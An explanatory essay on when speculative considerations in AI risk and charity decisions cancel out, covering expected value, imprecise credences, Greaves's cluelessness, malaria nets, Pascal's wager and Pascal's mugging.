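# When Speculative Considerations Cancel Out in AI Risk Prioritization

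## The question and the concepts it needs

AI risk prioritization is the choice among ways of reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as which research to fund or which laws to support. Some reasons for these choices rest on good evidence, while others are speculative because they depend on long chains of cause and effect or on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. Speculative reasons often appear on both sides of the same choice, and people then commonly say that these reasons cancel out and decide by whatever is left. Moral philosophers have long argued the same way in response to the worry that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act. This argument is sound in some cases, but in others it merely assumes that the reasons balance when comparing them would be hard.

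### A grant and its effects

Suppose a funder must decide whether to pay a small group to build tests that detect when an AI model deceives its users. One benefit is solid, because the group has done similar work before and several developers have asked for the tests. Two other stories are speculative. In one, the tests become a legal standard, and years later a regulator uses it to block the release of a dangerous system. In the other, the tests help developers fix the faults that were keeping customers away, investment rises sharply, and dangerous systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

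The solid benefit and the two stories are *considerations*, which are reasons to think that an act makes the outcome better or worse. The *sign* of an act is positive if its total effect is better than that of the alternative, which here is refusing the grant, and negative if it is worse. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether the sign is positive or negative. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) explains the sign of a thing as whether we want more of it or less.

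To go further, the funder needs numbers. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say that the solid benefit is certain and worth 2 units, that the funder gives each speculative story a credence of 0.01, and that the disaster averted in one story and the disaster hastened in the other are worth +500 and −500. Then

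expected value = (1 × 2) + (0.01 × 500) − (0.01 × 500) = 2 + 5 − 5 = 2.

The speculative stories cancel out, so the solid benefit determines whether the grant is good. But this result depends on credences that the funder can hardly measure. If the credence in the harmful story is 0.016 instead of 0.01, that story contributes −8 and the total falls to −1, which turns a good grant into a bad one.

The funder may well feel that nothing in the evidence picks out 0.01 over 0.016. An *imprecise credence* is a belief that takes the form of a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Let the funder's committee agree on 0.01 for the helpful story but spread from 0.005 to 0.02 on the harmful one. The expected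 value of the grant then runs from 2 + 5 − 2.5 = 4.5 down to 2 + 5 − 10 = −3. Some members would pay and others would refuse. (Philosophers dispute whether a rational person may leave it there or must settle on a single number.)

### Cancelling in fact and cancelling in expectation

Good and bad effects *cancel in fact* when the ones that actually occur add up to about zero. They *cancel in expectation* when they add up to zero after each is weighted by its probability, whatever then happens.

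Gains and losses can cancel in fact or only in expectation. Someone who bets $100 on heads with one friend and $100 on tails with another breaks even on every toss, so her gains and losses cancel in fact. If she makes only the first bet and the coin is fair, the bet's expected value is (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 100) = 0, but she ends up either $100 richer or $100 poorer.

Repeating the bet does not bring her back to zero either. After 100 tosses she will be, on average, about $800 ahead or behind, and after 10,000 tosses about $8,000. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses this result to argue against the hope that the unforeseen effects of an act will actually cancel out. If the effects are independent and similar in size, the typical distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of their number. But the expected value of the whole series stays at zero no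 matter how many tosses she makes. Greaves therefore looks to expected value, calculated from the credences a person holds when deciding, as a standard that can guide a choice when the outcome is unknown.

A claim that speculative considerations cancel nearly always has to be about their expected value. The funder cannot mean that neither story will matter, because if either comes true, its effect will be 250 times as large as the solid benefit.

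### Four situations behind one phrase

Someone who says "it cancels out" may be in any of four positions, and only two of them yield zero.

| Situation | What the funder has to go on | What the considerations add to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal estimates | Two estimated effects of the same size, such as +5 and −5 | 0 |
| Partial offset | Two estimated effects of different size, such as +6 and −5 | +1 |
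| Matching ignorance | Unknown effects, with the same evidence about both acts | 0 in expectation |
| Conflicting reasons | Unknown effects, with different reasons on each side and no way to weigh them | No definite number |

Two opposing considerations cancel if their estimated sizes are equal, but someone has to have made the estimates. Two estimates made separately from different evidence would be unlikely to match exactly. When someone reports a match but can't give either figure, there is good reason to suspect that they assumed the two were equal before estimating either.

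Honest estimates are more likely to produce a partial offset. If the credence in the helpful story rises to 0.012, it contributes +6 against −5. People will still call this cancelling in conversation, because most of each effect is offset, but the remaining +1 can decide the choice. If a second group offers a project worth 2.5, a funder who rounds the remainder down to zero values the test builders' project at 2 and backs the second group. Keeping the remainder raises that value to 3, so the funder backs the test builders instead.

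Matching ignorance concerns effects that nobody can trace. The grant might pay a salary that lets a researcher move to another city, which changes who meets whom there, and decades later a grandchild of two people who met might start or prevent a war. Refusing the grant also changes who meets whom, and the funder has no more reason to connect the war with one decision than with the other. If swapping the two acts in a story produces another that is exactly as plausible, Greaves calls the second story a *precise counterpart* of the first. Greaves argues that a person should give the two stories equal credence, much as someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should give heads a credence of one half, since any other number would be arbitrary. The two stories' contributions then sum to exactly zero, and Greaves regards this "simple cluelessness" as harmless. *The Cluelessness Objection*,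 an essay from an online guide to utilitarianism, argues that saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved, even though we know little about the distant future. By the same reasoning, untraceable effects leave the grant's expected value at 2 units.

The stories about the legal standard and the eager customers are different, because neither has a precise counterpart. If the acts in the second story are swapped, *refusing* to pay for tests removes the faults from developers' products, which nobody has any reason to believe. Each story gives a real reason for one side, but the reasons rest on unrelated facts, one about how regulators adopt standards and the other about what puts customers off, and the funder has no common scale for comparing them. Greaves calls the result of such conflicting reasons "complex cluelessness". According to Greaves, no plausible principle requires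 equal credence in a claim and its denial merely because the arguments for each are inconclusive. That seems right. If the funder wrote down a zero here, they would be claiming that the evidence balances, which they have not found.

Conflicting considerations can still cancel out to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one reporting that a coin leans towards heads and the other that it leans towards tails. If they agree on how far it leans, a listener who knows they are equally reliable can reasonably treat their reports as offsetting each other. The funder doesn't know that the two stories are equally reliable.

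Another, cruder mistake is to conclude from complete uncertainty about the future of AI that things will be fine. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an essay replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, describes people who reason this way. Their conclusion is a forecast, and complete uncertainty gives them no basis for it.

### Equally good and incomparable

If everything that bears on a choice sums to zero, the two options are *equally good*. When conflicting reasons leave no definite number, the options may instead be *incomparable*: neither is better, and they are not equally good either. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for this and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower class of cases.)

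The difference shows when one option improves slightly. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay for instance, would have to be better than the musical one, but it did not seem so to Raz. Adding a small advantage to one option to see whether it breaks an apparent tie is called *sweetening*.

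The funder can run the same test. Suppose we leave out the solid benefit and value the two speculative stories at +5 and −5, so that paying and refusing are exactly tied. If the group then offers a free training day worth 0.5, the grant becomes the better option. With the imprecise credences described earlier, the expected value of the grant ran from −3 to 4.5. The training day moves that range to between −2.5 and 5, which leaves the committee as divided as before. The solid benefit of 2 was also a sweetening. It settles the choice if the speculative stories sum to zero, but not if the range around them is wide. A funder who sets the stories aside and goes by the solid benefit has therefore assumed that they sum to zero.

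The two conditions also call for different attitudes. Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes indifference from indecision. An indifferent person has determined that two options are equally preferable, while an indecisive person prefers neither without having determined this. Greaves makes a similar point with Buridan's ass, which, in the old story, starves between two equally good options because it cannot find a reason to prefer either. Most people would just pick one and feel no unease. A donor torn between two serious and opposed arguments does feel uneasy, and Greaves takes this as a sign, though an uncertain one, that the donor's situation is not just a tie.

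Not everyone accepts that options can be incomparable. Some philosophers think that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we don't know which. John Broome and others attribute apparent incomparability to vagueness, because "better than" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. The funder need not take a side, because on all of these accounts, failing to rank two options is different from discovering that they are equal.

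### Why the matter weighs heavily in AI risk

When the stakes are large, treating a small difference in probability as zero can cause a serious error. In the funder's example, with 500 units at stake in each story, the harmful story has to be likelier than the helpful one by 0.004 to wipe out the solid benefit. With 500,000 units at stake, a gap of four in a million is enough. Nobody can measure credences in novel events that finely, so at such stakes a claim that the two stories balance needs some other support, such as a symmetry between the two acts. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that indirect effects are both overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He also argues that no compelling theory of choice takes long-run effects into account, respects the depth of this uncertainty and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, people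 who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they give.

A lot of money now depends on such judgments. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Few people are available to examine the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the same organisation, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years and mostly depend on very few advisers.

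Those advisers get little feedback. Bostrom points out that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and learned from the results, but no one has practice in steering the far future. Arguments about how to steer it therefore tend to reverse one another. Bostrom's example is public funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Nanotechnology promises medicines and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons, which is a reason not to. The next argument favors funding again, because if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it. The one after that opposes funding, because the responsible people are already ahead and more money would only leave less time to prepare. Bostrom carries the sequence several steps further and sees no clear reason to think it ends where he stops.

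Side effects can be larger than the intended effect. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everybody a little time. The department's work may contribute to AI, which Bostrom would prefer to arrive somewhat more slowly than it otherwise would. The list's main effect might therefore be to speed up AI slightly, and the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. This is a conjecture unsupported by measurement, and few people would give up a mailing list because of it. The link between work and side effect is much more direct for someone who works on AI itself.

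When someone sets speculative considerations aside because they cancel, it is fair to ask why they cancel. The estimates on each side may be equal, or the person may be equally ignorant about the consequences of each act. But the person may only have found the comparison difficult. In that case the considerations have not cancelled, and the question is how to choose when no one knows how to weigh them.

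## Helping a stranger and giving bednets: two kinds of unforeseeable effect

Greaves develops her account of cluelessness by comparing two good deeds, helping an old lady across the road and paying for bednets that protect children from malaria. Both acts have enormous effects that nobody can predict, but Greaves argues that these effects cancel out only in the first case.

### The old lady and the pond

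Suppose a man walking home stops to help an old lady cross the road. For the rest of the day, they both reach every point on their routes slightly earlier or later than they would have. They hold up other people by a few seconds, and those people hold up others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The parents then have a different child, and everything that child and its descendants do results in part from the man's help.

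Some philosophers had hoped that such effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's influence shrinks to trifling changes spread over a wide area, because later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act a person chooses. In 1973, J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to "the furthermost ripples on a pond". The changes in which children are conceived undermine this hope. Many of the things one child does that another would not have done matter more than one safe crossing, and the number of people whose existence depends on the crossing rises with each generation.

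### Why the far effects do not cancel in fact

Another reply is that the far effects stay large but balance one another. The economist Tyler Cowen accepted this for big actions at least, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey found it plausible while granting that there was no evidence for it. Greaves rejects it for the reason already seen in the coin bets, which mathematicians study as random walks.

Let the crossing have 10,000 far effects, each equally likely to add 1 to the value of the future or to subtract 1, and each independent of the others. The average of a single effect is 0, so the expected total is 0 as well. To see how far the total usually lies from zero, start with squares. The square of a single effect is always 1. When effects are independent, their average squares add up, so the average square of the total is 10,000, and the square root of that is 100. The average distance from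 zero is somewhat smaller:

√(2 × 10,000 / π) ≈ 80.

The far effects mostly cancel, since 10,000 effects of the same sign would have added up to 10,000. But if the old lady's safe crossing is worth 1, a typical far total is still 80 times as large. The far effects add up to exactly zero less than 1 percent of the time. About 49.6 percent of the time they add up to −2 or worse, and the man would have done better to walk on. Helping therefore turns out better in about 50.4 percent of cases. Greaves likewise concludes, more generally, that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

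The calculation assumes the effects are independent, and real effects may be linked. But the total would stay near zero only if each bad effect tended to cause a good one, and nothing about crossing a road suggests that.

*Maximal cluelessness* recounts the story of Johann Kühberger, later a cathedral musician in Passau, who told a priest that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, his kind act had some of the worst consequences in history.

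### Why they cancel in expectation

The man at the roadside can't know how things will turn out, so he has to go by expected value. Take one of Greaves's examples, in which helping the old lady leads through some chain of meetings and births to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Call the harm D, and let p be the man's credence that the dictator appears if he helps and does not appear if he walks on. Now swap the two acts, so that the dictator appears if he walks on and does not appear if he helps. This is the precise counterpart of the first story. The man has no reason to find it more or less likely, so his credence in it is also p. Together, the two stories change the expected value of helping, compared with walking on, by

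p × (−D) + p × (+D) = 0.

He can repeat this for every untraceable effect, good or bad, and the sum remains zero, so only the crossing itself counts, and it is worth 1.

He only needs to judge that p is the same in both stories, without estimating p or D. He also doesn't need to know the expected value of helping by itself, which would require forecasting the whole future. The philosopher Fred Feldman assumed that he would need to know this, and concluded that we are even more clueless about expected value than about actual results. Greaves replies that a choice depends only on the difference in expected value between two acts.

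She counts an effect as *foreseeable* if someone has clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than the other act does, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. A tiny probability is therefore not enough to place an effect among those that cancel out in her argument.

### Lenman's objection

The philosopher James Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2000 paper. His target was consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), sets out his argument in steps. Acts that affect who comes into existence have vast consequences that we cannot work out. Many of the most important acts are of this sort, including Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. If rightness depended on actual consequences, we could hardly tell whether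 that decision was wrong. But we can tell, so consequentialism is false.

Judging acts by their expected value rather than their actual consequences avoids this conclusion if the far effects sum to zero. That assumption depends on the *principle of indifference*, which says that someone with no more evidence for one possibility than for another must give them equal credence. Lenman thinks the principle is false, and many philosophers of probability agree.

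Their main reason is the *problem of multiple partitions*. For example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover is a single color. Indifference gives red a credence of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/5 if you divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and any other color. Both answers follow from the same ignorance, and they cannot both be right.

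The principle can give conflicting answers even when both ways of dividing up the possibilities are natural. In those cases we can't reply, as one might for the book, that neither division is natural and so the principle doesn't apply. Suppose a driver covers 60 miles at a steady speed and takes between one and two hours. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible times, the chance that the trip takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible speeds, from 30 to 60 miles an hour, the chance is 2/3, because the trip takes less than an hour and a half only if the speed is above 40. Time and speed are equally natural ways to describe a journey.

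Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle fails, at least if we are generous about what counts as equal evidence, but she denies that we must therefore give up all reasoning of this kind. Statisticians who interpret a medical trial commonly start from a "flat" prior, which is a version of indifference. A patient who refused every such assumption would have no grounds for believing a doctor about what a test result means. Without any such principle, we could not criticise someone who is 90 percent confident that helping the old lady will cause a disaster while admitting they have no reason to be.

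Greaves admits that nobody has stated exactly when indifference is allowed, and she relies on the intuition that it works in the old lady's case. Intuition alone is weak support, but the crossing has a feature that the book and the journey lack: swapping the acts in one of its two possibilities gives the other. If we split the dictator story into ten versions, one for each country where the dictator might rule, the swapped story splits into the same ten versions. However finely we divide the possibilities, each one still has its partner. To get unequal credences, we would have to divide the stories about helping more finely than the stories about walking on, and we have no reason to do that.

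Some of Lenman's critics add that large unknown stakes do not make known ones smaller. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, even if he accepts the principle of indifference, a human life is worth no less because other lives may also be at stake. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum essay that shares its title with Lenman's paper, defends ordinary expected value judgments in the same way. It also separates what matters from whether we can reliably track it, so Lenman could be right about our ignorance but wrong about consequentialism.

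### Malaria nets

The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets. When Greaves wrote her paper, charity evaluators regularly ranked the foundation at the top because of the deaths it averts among children under five. In slides on the same subject, Greaves uses a cost of $3,000 per life saved and counts the benefit to the child as 60 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. That comes to $50 per QALY, which is very cheap.

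But saving a child also affects other people. Greaves thinks that these further effects almost certainly add up to more than 60 QALYs, and that we don't know whether they are good or bad. This is a case of complex cluelessness, for which she sets three conditions:

1. There are reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better, as a systematic tendency, than those of the other.
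2. There are also reasons to expect the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons.

Population is the main example. A saved child adds one person to the world, and later perhaps that person's children. But parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will make the population smaller. *Maximal cluelessness* cites many studies in which falling fertility offsets the deaths prevented, and others in which births fall by less than one for each death prevented. Some of these studies compare countries, while others follow households or use historical accidents as natural experiments, so their results are hard to combine.

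*The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa* uses the rapid spread of bednets since the mid-2000s to separate their effect from other trends. Child deaths fell, as expected. But fertility rose in the short run, even though people wanted fewer children and used more contraception, partly because they became better able to conceive and more sexually active.

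Even if we knew that nets enlarge the population, we would still have to decide whether that is good. More people put more strain on farmland and wild species. They may also produce more inventions, and some philosophers hold that an additional life worth living is good in itself. Giving nets may also have political effects. The political scientist Emily Clough worries that when foreigners pay for health services, governments provide less themselves and citizens demand less of them.

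All this can easily decide whether the donation is worthwhile. Suppose that the knock-on effects of saving one child amount to 200 QALYs, for better or for worse. If each direction has a credence of 0.5, they cancel and the donation is worth 60. If the credences are 0.35 for better and 0.65 for worse, the total is

60 + (0.35 × 200) − (0.65 × 200) = 60 + 70 − 130 = 0.

A donor who had read every study mentioned above would still struggle to say which pair of credences is right.

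Greaves accepts that the arguments about population are symmetrical only in the sense that there are inconclusive reasons on both sides, ignoring what those reasons are. In a truly symmetrical case, either option could lead to the same outcome in the same way. Moving my hand to the left might disturb the air in a way that eventually leads to a hurricane in Bangladesh, then an uprising, and then democratic reform, but keeping my hand still might do the same by the same steps. The case that the world has too many people depends on such things as soil and species loss, while the case that it has too few depends on such things as the sources of invention. Swapping giving with not giving doesn't turn either case into the other.

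### Is any act perfectly symmetrical?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between the two cases fails. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable. Some of them may become effective altruists and give to the sort of charity that Greaves finds puzzling. Helping someone across the road would then raise all the same difficulties as giving malaria nets. Yim expects that as social science advances, researchers will find that most acts that affect other people have systematic effects of this kind.

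Critics on an effective altruism forum make the same point by comparing one possible effect of the man's help with its opposite. A bystander who sees him help may come to regard kindness as more normal. It is clearly less plausible that seeing the same act would lead the bystander to regard unkindness as more normal.

Defenders of the distinction have looked for cleaner examples. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell, 2019) uses the choice between conceiving a child on a Tuesday and on a Wednesday. Critics again have replies. Hospital staff may be more tired on some days of the week than on others, which could affect the birth. A day's delay may also mean missing the short period in which conception is possible, so that there is no child. Someone then proposed choosing between two identical chairs, and a critic pointed out that one of them would be nearer.

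These objections show that few acts, if any, are perfectly symmetrical. They are less of a problem for the argument from precise counterparts, because that argument applies to effects one at a time. Helping the old lady has countless effects through shuffled meetings and conceptions, which still pair off exactly, and a few through example and gratitude, which do not. The man is therefore justified in ignoring the dictator, but not the grandchildren.

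Whether he can dismiss the story about the grandchildren as too far-fetched depends on the stakes. If the story ends in something worth ten million safe crossings, and helping changes its probability by one in ten million, that change is worth as much as the crossing itself. So he can't ignore the story just because it is almost equally likely whether or not he helps.

The forum critics' better reason for setting such stories aside is that anyone can invent endless ones for any decision, so a person who tried to weigh them all would never act. The time is usually better used elsewhere. This is a sound reason for the man to stop thinking and help, but it concerns the value of further inquiry, not whether the stories sum to zero. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend a similar position in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They distinguish which act is best from which way of deciding is rational,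 and argue that simple rules of thumb are often a rational way to make ordinary decisions, even for people who are clueless about the long run.

Greaves raises a doubt about her own account. Choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine all meet her three conditions, and so does a government's decision to go to war. Yet most people make their everyday choices with some arbitrariness and are not greatly troubled. She leaves open whether donors are too troubled by the same arbitrariness or the three conditions fail to explain their unease. She also allows that a sceptic may be right that everyone should simply settle on a precise credence and maximise expected value. A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen’s “Maximal Cluelessness”* agrees, arguing that credences should be precise and that the case for cluelessness would apply equally to self-interested choices. But a donor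 who follows this advice still has to choose a number for the population effects, and cannot derive it from symmetry.

### What follows for donors

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen applies the problem to a choice that effective altruists consider easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children for about $7,500 each on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that donors should prefer to save lives, because saving a child's life matters more than granting a child's wish.

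Mogensen replies that this holds only if everything else is equal. The donor's choice may slightly change the environment or the pace of invention, and thereby the risk of human extinction. On some estimates of how many people could live in the future, changing that risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would outweigh every direct benefit. Nobody knows whether malaria nets raise or lower the risk. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable donor's imprecise credences should include some on which granting the wish has the higher expected value. Under one plausible rule for such credences, an option is acceptable unless another option is better according to every credence in the set. By that rule, the donor need not prefer either the nets or the wish.

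The conclusion sounds absurd, and one can challenge the argument for it at several points. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that a rational person's credences must be spread so widely, and relies on the intuition that our evidence is too poor for anything narrower. He also considers what happens when donors have more than two options. Someone who fears that nets will cause overpopulation could fund family planning, which is a more obvious alternative than paying for a sick child to be a superhero for a day. If there were a better remedy of this kind for every worry about nets, a stricter rule would exclude paying for the child's wish. Mogensen is unsure that such remedies exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have failed or done harm.

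A critic in the discussion of *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* argues that a malaria donor should worry only if long-term effects matter more in expectation than short-term ones and we can get better at predicting them by studying them directly. The second condition is a good test of whether to fund more research but a poor test of whether the donation does good, because an effect that nobody can study may still be large and favor one side. By contrast, the essay *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates the problem by leaving out matters about which we are especially clueless.

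Mogensen doubts that donors can avoid this problem by funding work aimed directly at the long-run future, such as warning people about the dangers of AI or synthetic biology. Nobody can observe whether such work succeeds over the centuries that matter, so donors must rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in fields where people can check them. He suspects that even someone who cared only about doing good would not be obliged to choose these projects. He is still inclined to believe that effective altruists have their priorities right, though he cannot supply the theory of choice that would justify them.

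## Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging: opposing long shots

A *long shot* is a scenario with a very small probability and very large stakes. People often answer one long shot with another that supports the opposite choice, and conclude that the two cancel out. The best-known example is a reply to the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that we should bet on the existence of God.

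### Pascal's wager

Pascal thought reason could not settle whether God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents his main argument as a choice between wagering for God, roughly by believing or trying to believe, and wagering against. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinite reward. The other three outcomes have finite values, written here as f₁, f₂ and f₃.

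| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The expected value of wagering for God is

(p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

for any p above zero, even one in a trillion. The expected value of wagering against God is finite. Anyone who maximises expected value therefore seems bound to wager for God.

The usual reply to Pascal's wager is the *many-gods objection*. In 1746 Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well in this way. His point was that the argument supports several incompatible religions at once. He did not claim that one god offsets another, which would require a god who rewards the opposite conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* credits the philosopher Michael Martin with one, a "perverse master" who might punish those who wager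 for him and reward those who don't.

Infinite values make it impossible to subtract the perverse master's contribution from that of Pascal's God. Suppose the perverse master gives an infinite reward to everyone who wagers against God. Both options then have infinite expected value, even if Pascal's God has a probability of one half and the perverse master one in a trillion. If the perverse master also inflicts an infinite punishment on those who wager for God, the expected value of wagering for God becomes ∞ − ∞. This is undefined because subtracting one infinite quantity from another can give different results: removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, but removing only the even ones leaves infinitely many. The two options therefore cannot be compared by expected value, because the difference between them is undefined rather than zero.

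Some defenders of the wager argue that probability still matters when expected values are infinite. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to bring the reward. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe a case that supports this, in which anyone offered either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of an infinite good would take the 0.9. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, therefore treat the many-gods objection as a formal problem that leaves the substance of the wager intact. If they are right, a rival god must be exactly as probable as Pascal's to offset it, and the objector has to argue that it is. Schlesinger and William Lycan argued that Pascal's God is more probable, because a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than a god with peculiar tastes.

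In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek raised a different objection, arguing that the conclusion does not follow even if we grant every premise. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is (½ × ∞) plus something finite, which is still ∞. The same holds for someone who will wager for God only if a particular lottery ticket wins, or who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. All these options tie with wagering for God outright, so the premises do not single it out.

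Bradley Monton replied that someone whose coin lands tails is back where they started and has the same reason to toss again. If they keep tossing, they will almost surely wager for God eventually. But someone who rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, and wagers for God only if they roll a 1, has just an even chance of ever doing so.

Defenders can avoid these problems by making the reward finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager has a finite audience, so among the people who give God any chance at all, one person gives the lowest chance. A large enough finite reward will persuade even that person. With a finite reward, we can also subtract expected values again, so we can ask how closely a rival has to match for the two to cancel.

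### The mugger's offer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill a vast number of people. The number is finite, but writing out its digits would take far more material than the known universe contains. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates every probability and never dismisses one as absurd. On a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description grows longer. A few extra symbols can describe vastly more victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

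*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

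Yudkowsky thought that the many-gods objection answers the original wager fairly easily, since one can argue that infinite values are all the same size. He saw that finite stakes are harder to handle because, unless the probabilities on each side cancel exactly, any tiny difference left will dominate the AI's decision.

### How close the match has to be

Take some smaller numbers. A mugger offers 10¹⁵ units of value for a wallet worth 1, and Pascal's credence that he will pay is 1 in 10 billion. The offer is worth

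10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 100,000.

Pascal then thinks of a mirror scenario, in which a being with the same powers pays 10¹⁵ units only to people who keep their wallets. Suppose this is 10 percent less likely. It gives him a reason worth 90,000 to refuse, which leaves

100,000 − 90,000 = 10,000

in favor of paying. The mirror scenario has offset nine-tenths of the offer, and the remainder is still worth ten thousand wallets. If the mirror scenario is 10 percent *more* likely, the remainder is −10,000 and Pascal should refuse even if the wallet is empty.

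The wallet's own value decides the matter only if the two credences differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so they must match to within one part in 100,000. If the mugger raises his offer to 10²⁰ units, they must match to within one part in 10 billion. As with the funder's grant, only a symmetry could support so close a match, and Pascal does not establish one by imagining a rival scenario.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) dramatises this mistake. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity from a plague, because the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation, so he buys it.

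The stranger then warns Pascal that every choice is like this. Driving to one shop might mean colliding with an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty against nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make a future leader who shops there more impulsive. He concludes that the risks balance and that he can choose either shop. The stranger replies that having a story on each side doesn't make the two equally plausible, and that the smallest difference is enough to settle the choice. The stranger is right, at least for someone who maximises expected value. One story depends on traffic near embassies and the other on the psychology of colour, so they are not exact counterparts.

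### Does the mugger's word count as evidence?

Hiller and Hasan (2023) give the best defence of cancelling in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They argue that the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility while opposing ones go unnoticed, such as another being rewarding Pascal for declining the offer. For each remote outcome of paying, they say, there is an outcome of refusing that is equally probable and equally rewarding, as far as Pascal can tell. For example, his wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he hands it over, or in his own sink if he keeps it.

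Hiller and Hasan do not claim that every small risk cancels out. An unnecessary drive is slightly more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, so a driver can't dismiss the harm just because it is tiny. They admit that their reply to Balfour works only where the risks are symmetrical, though they believe some of his are.

The defence therefore depends on whether the mugger's speech breaks the symmetry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example in which nobody has spoken. Typing QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering in some world outside our own, but it might just as well prevent it. We have no evidence either way, so indifference seems reasonable. The mugger, however, has said which action brings the reward. Some commenters argued that people keep their word more often than chance. Others answered that a man who makes an outrageous claim to get money is not a typical speaker.

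Hiller and Hasan go further and treat the speech as evidence against the mugger's claim. Someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little need for Pascal's wallet, but a swindler would want it. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in light of evidence, hearing the speech should lower Pascal's credence that the mugger has such powers.

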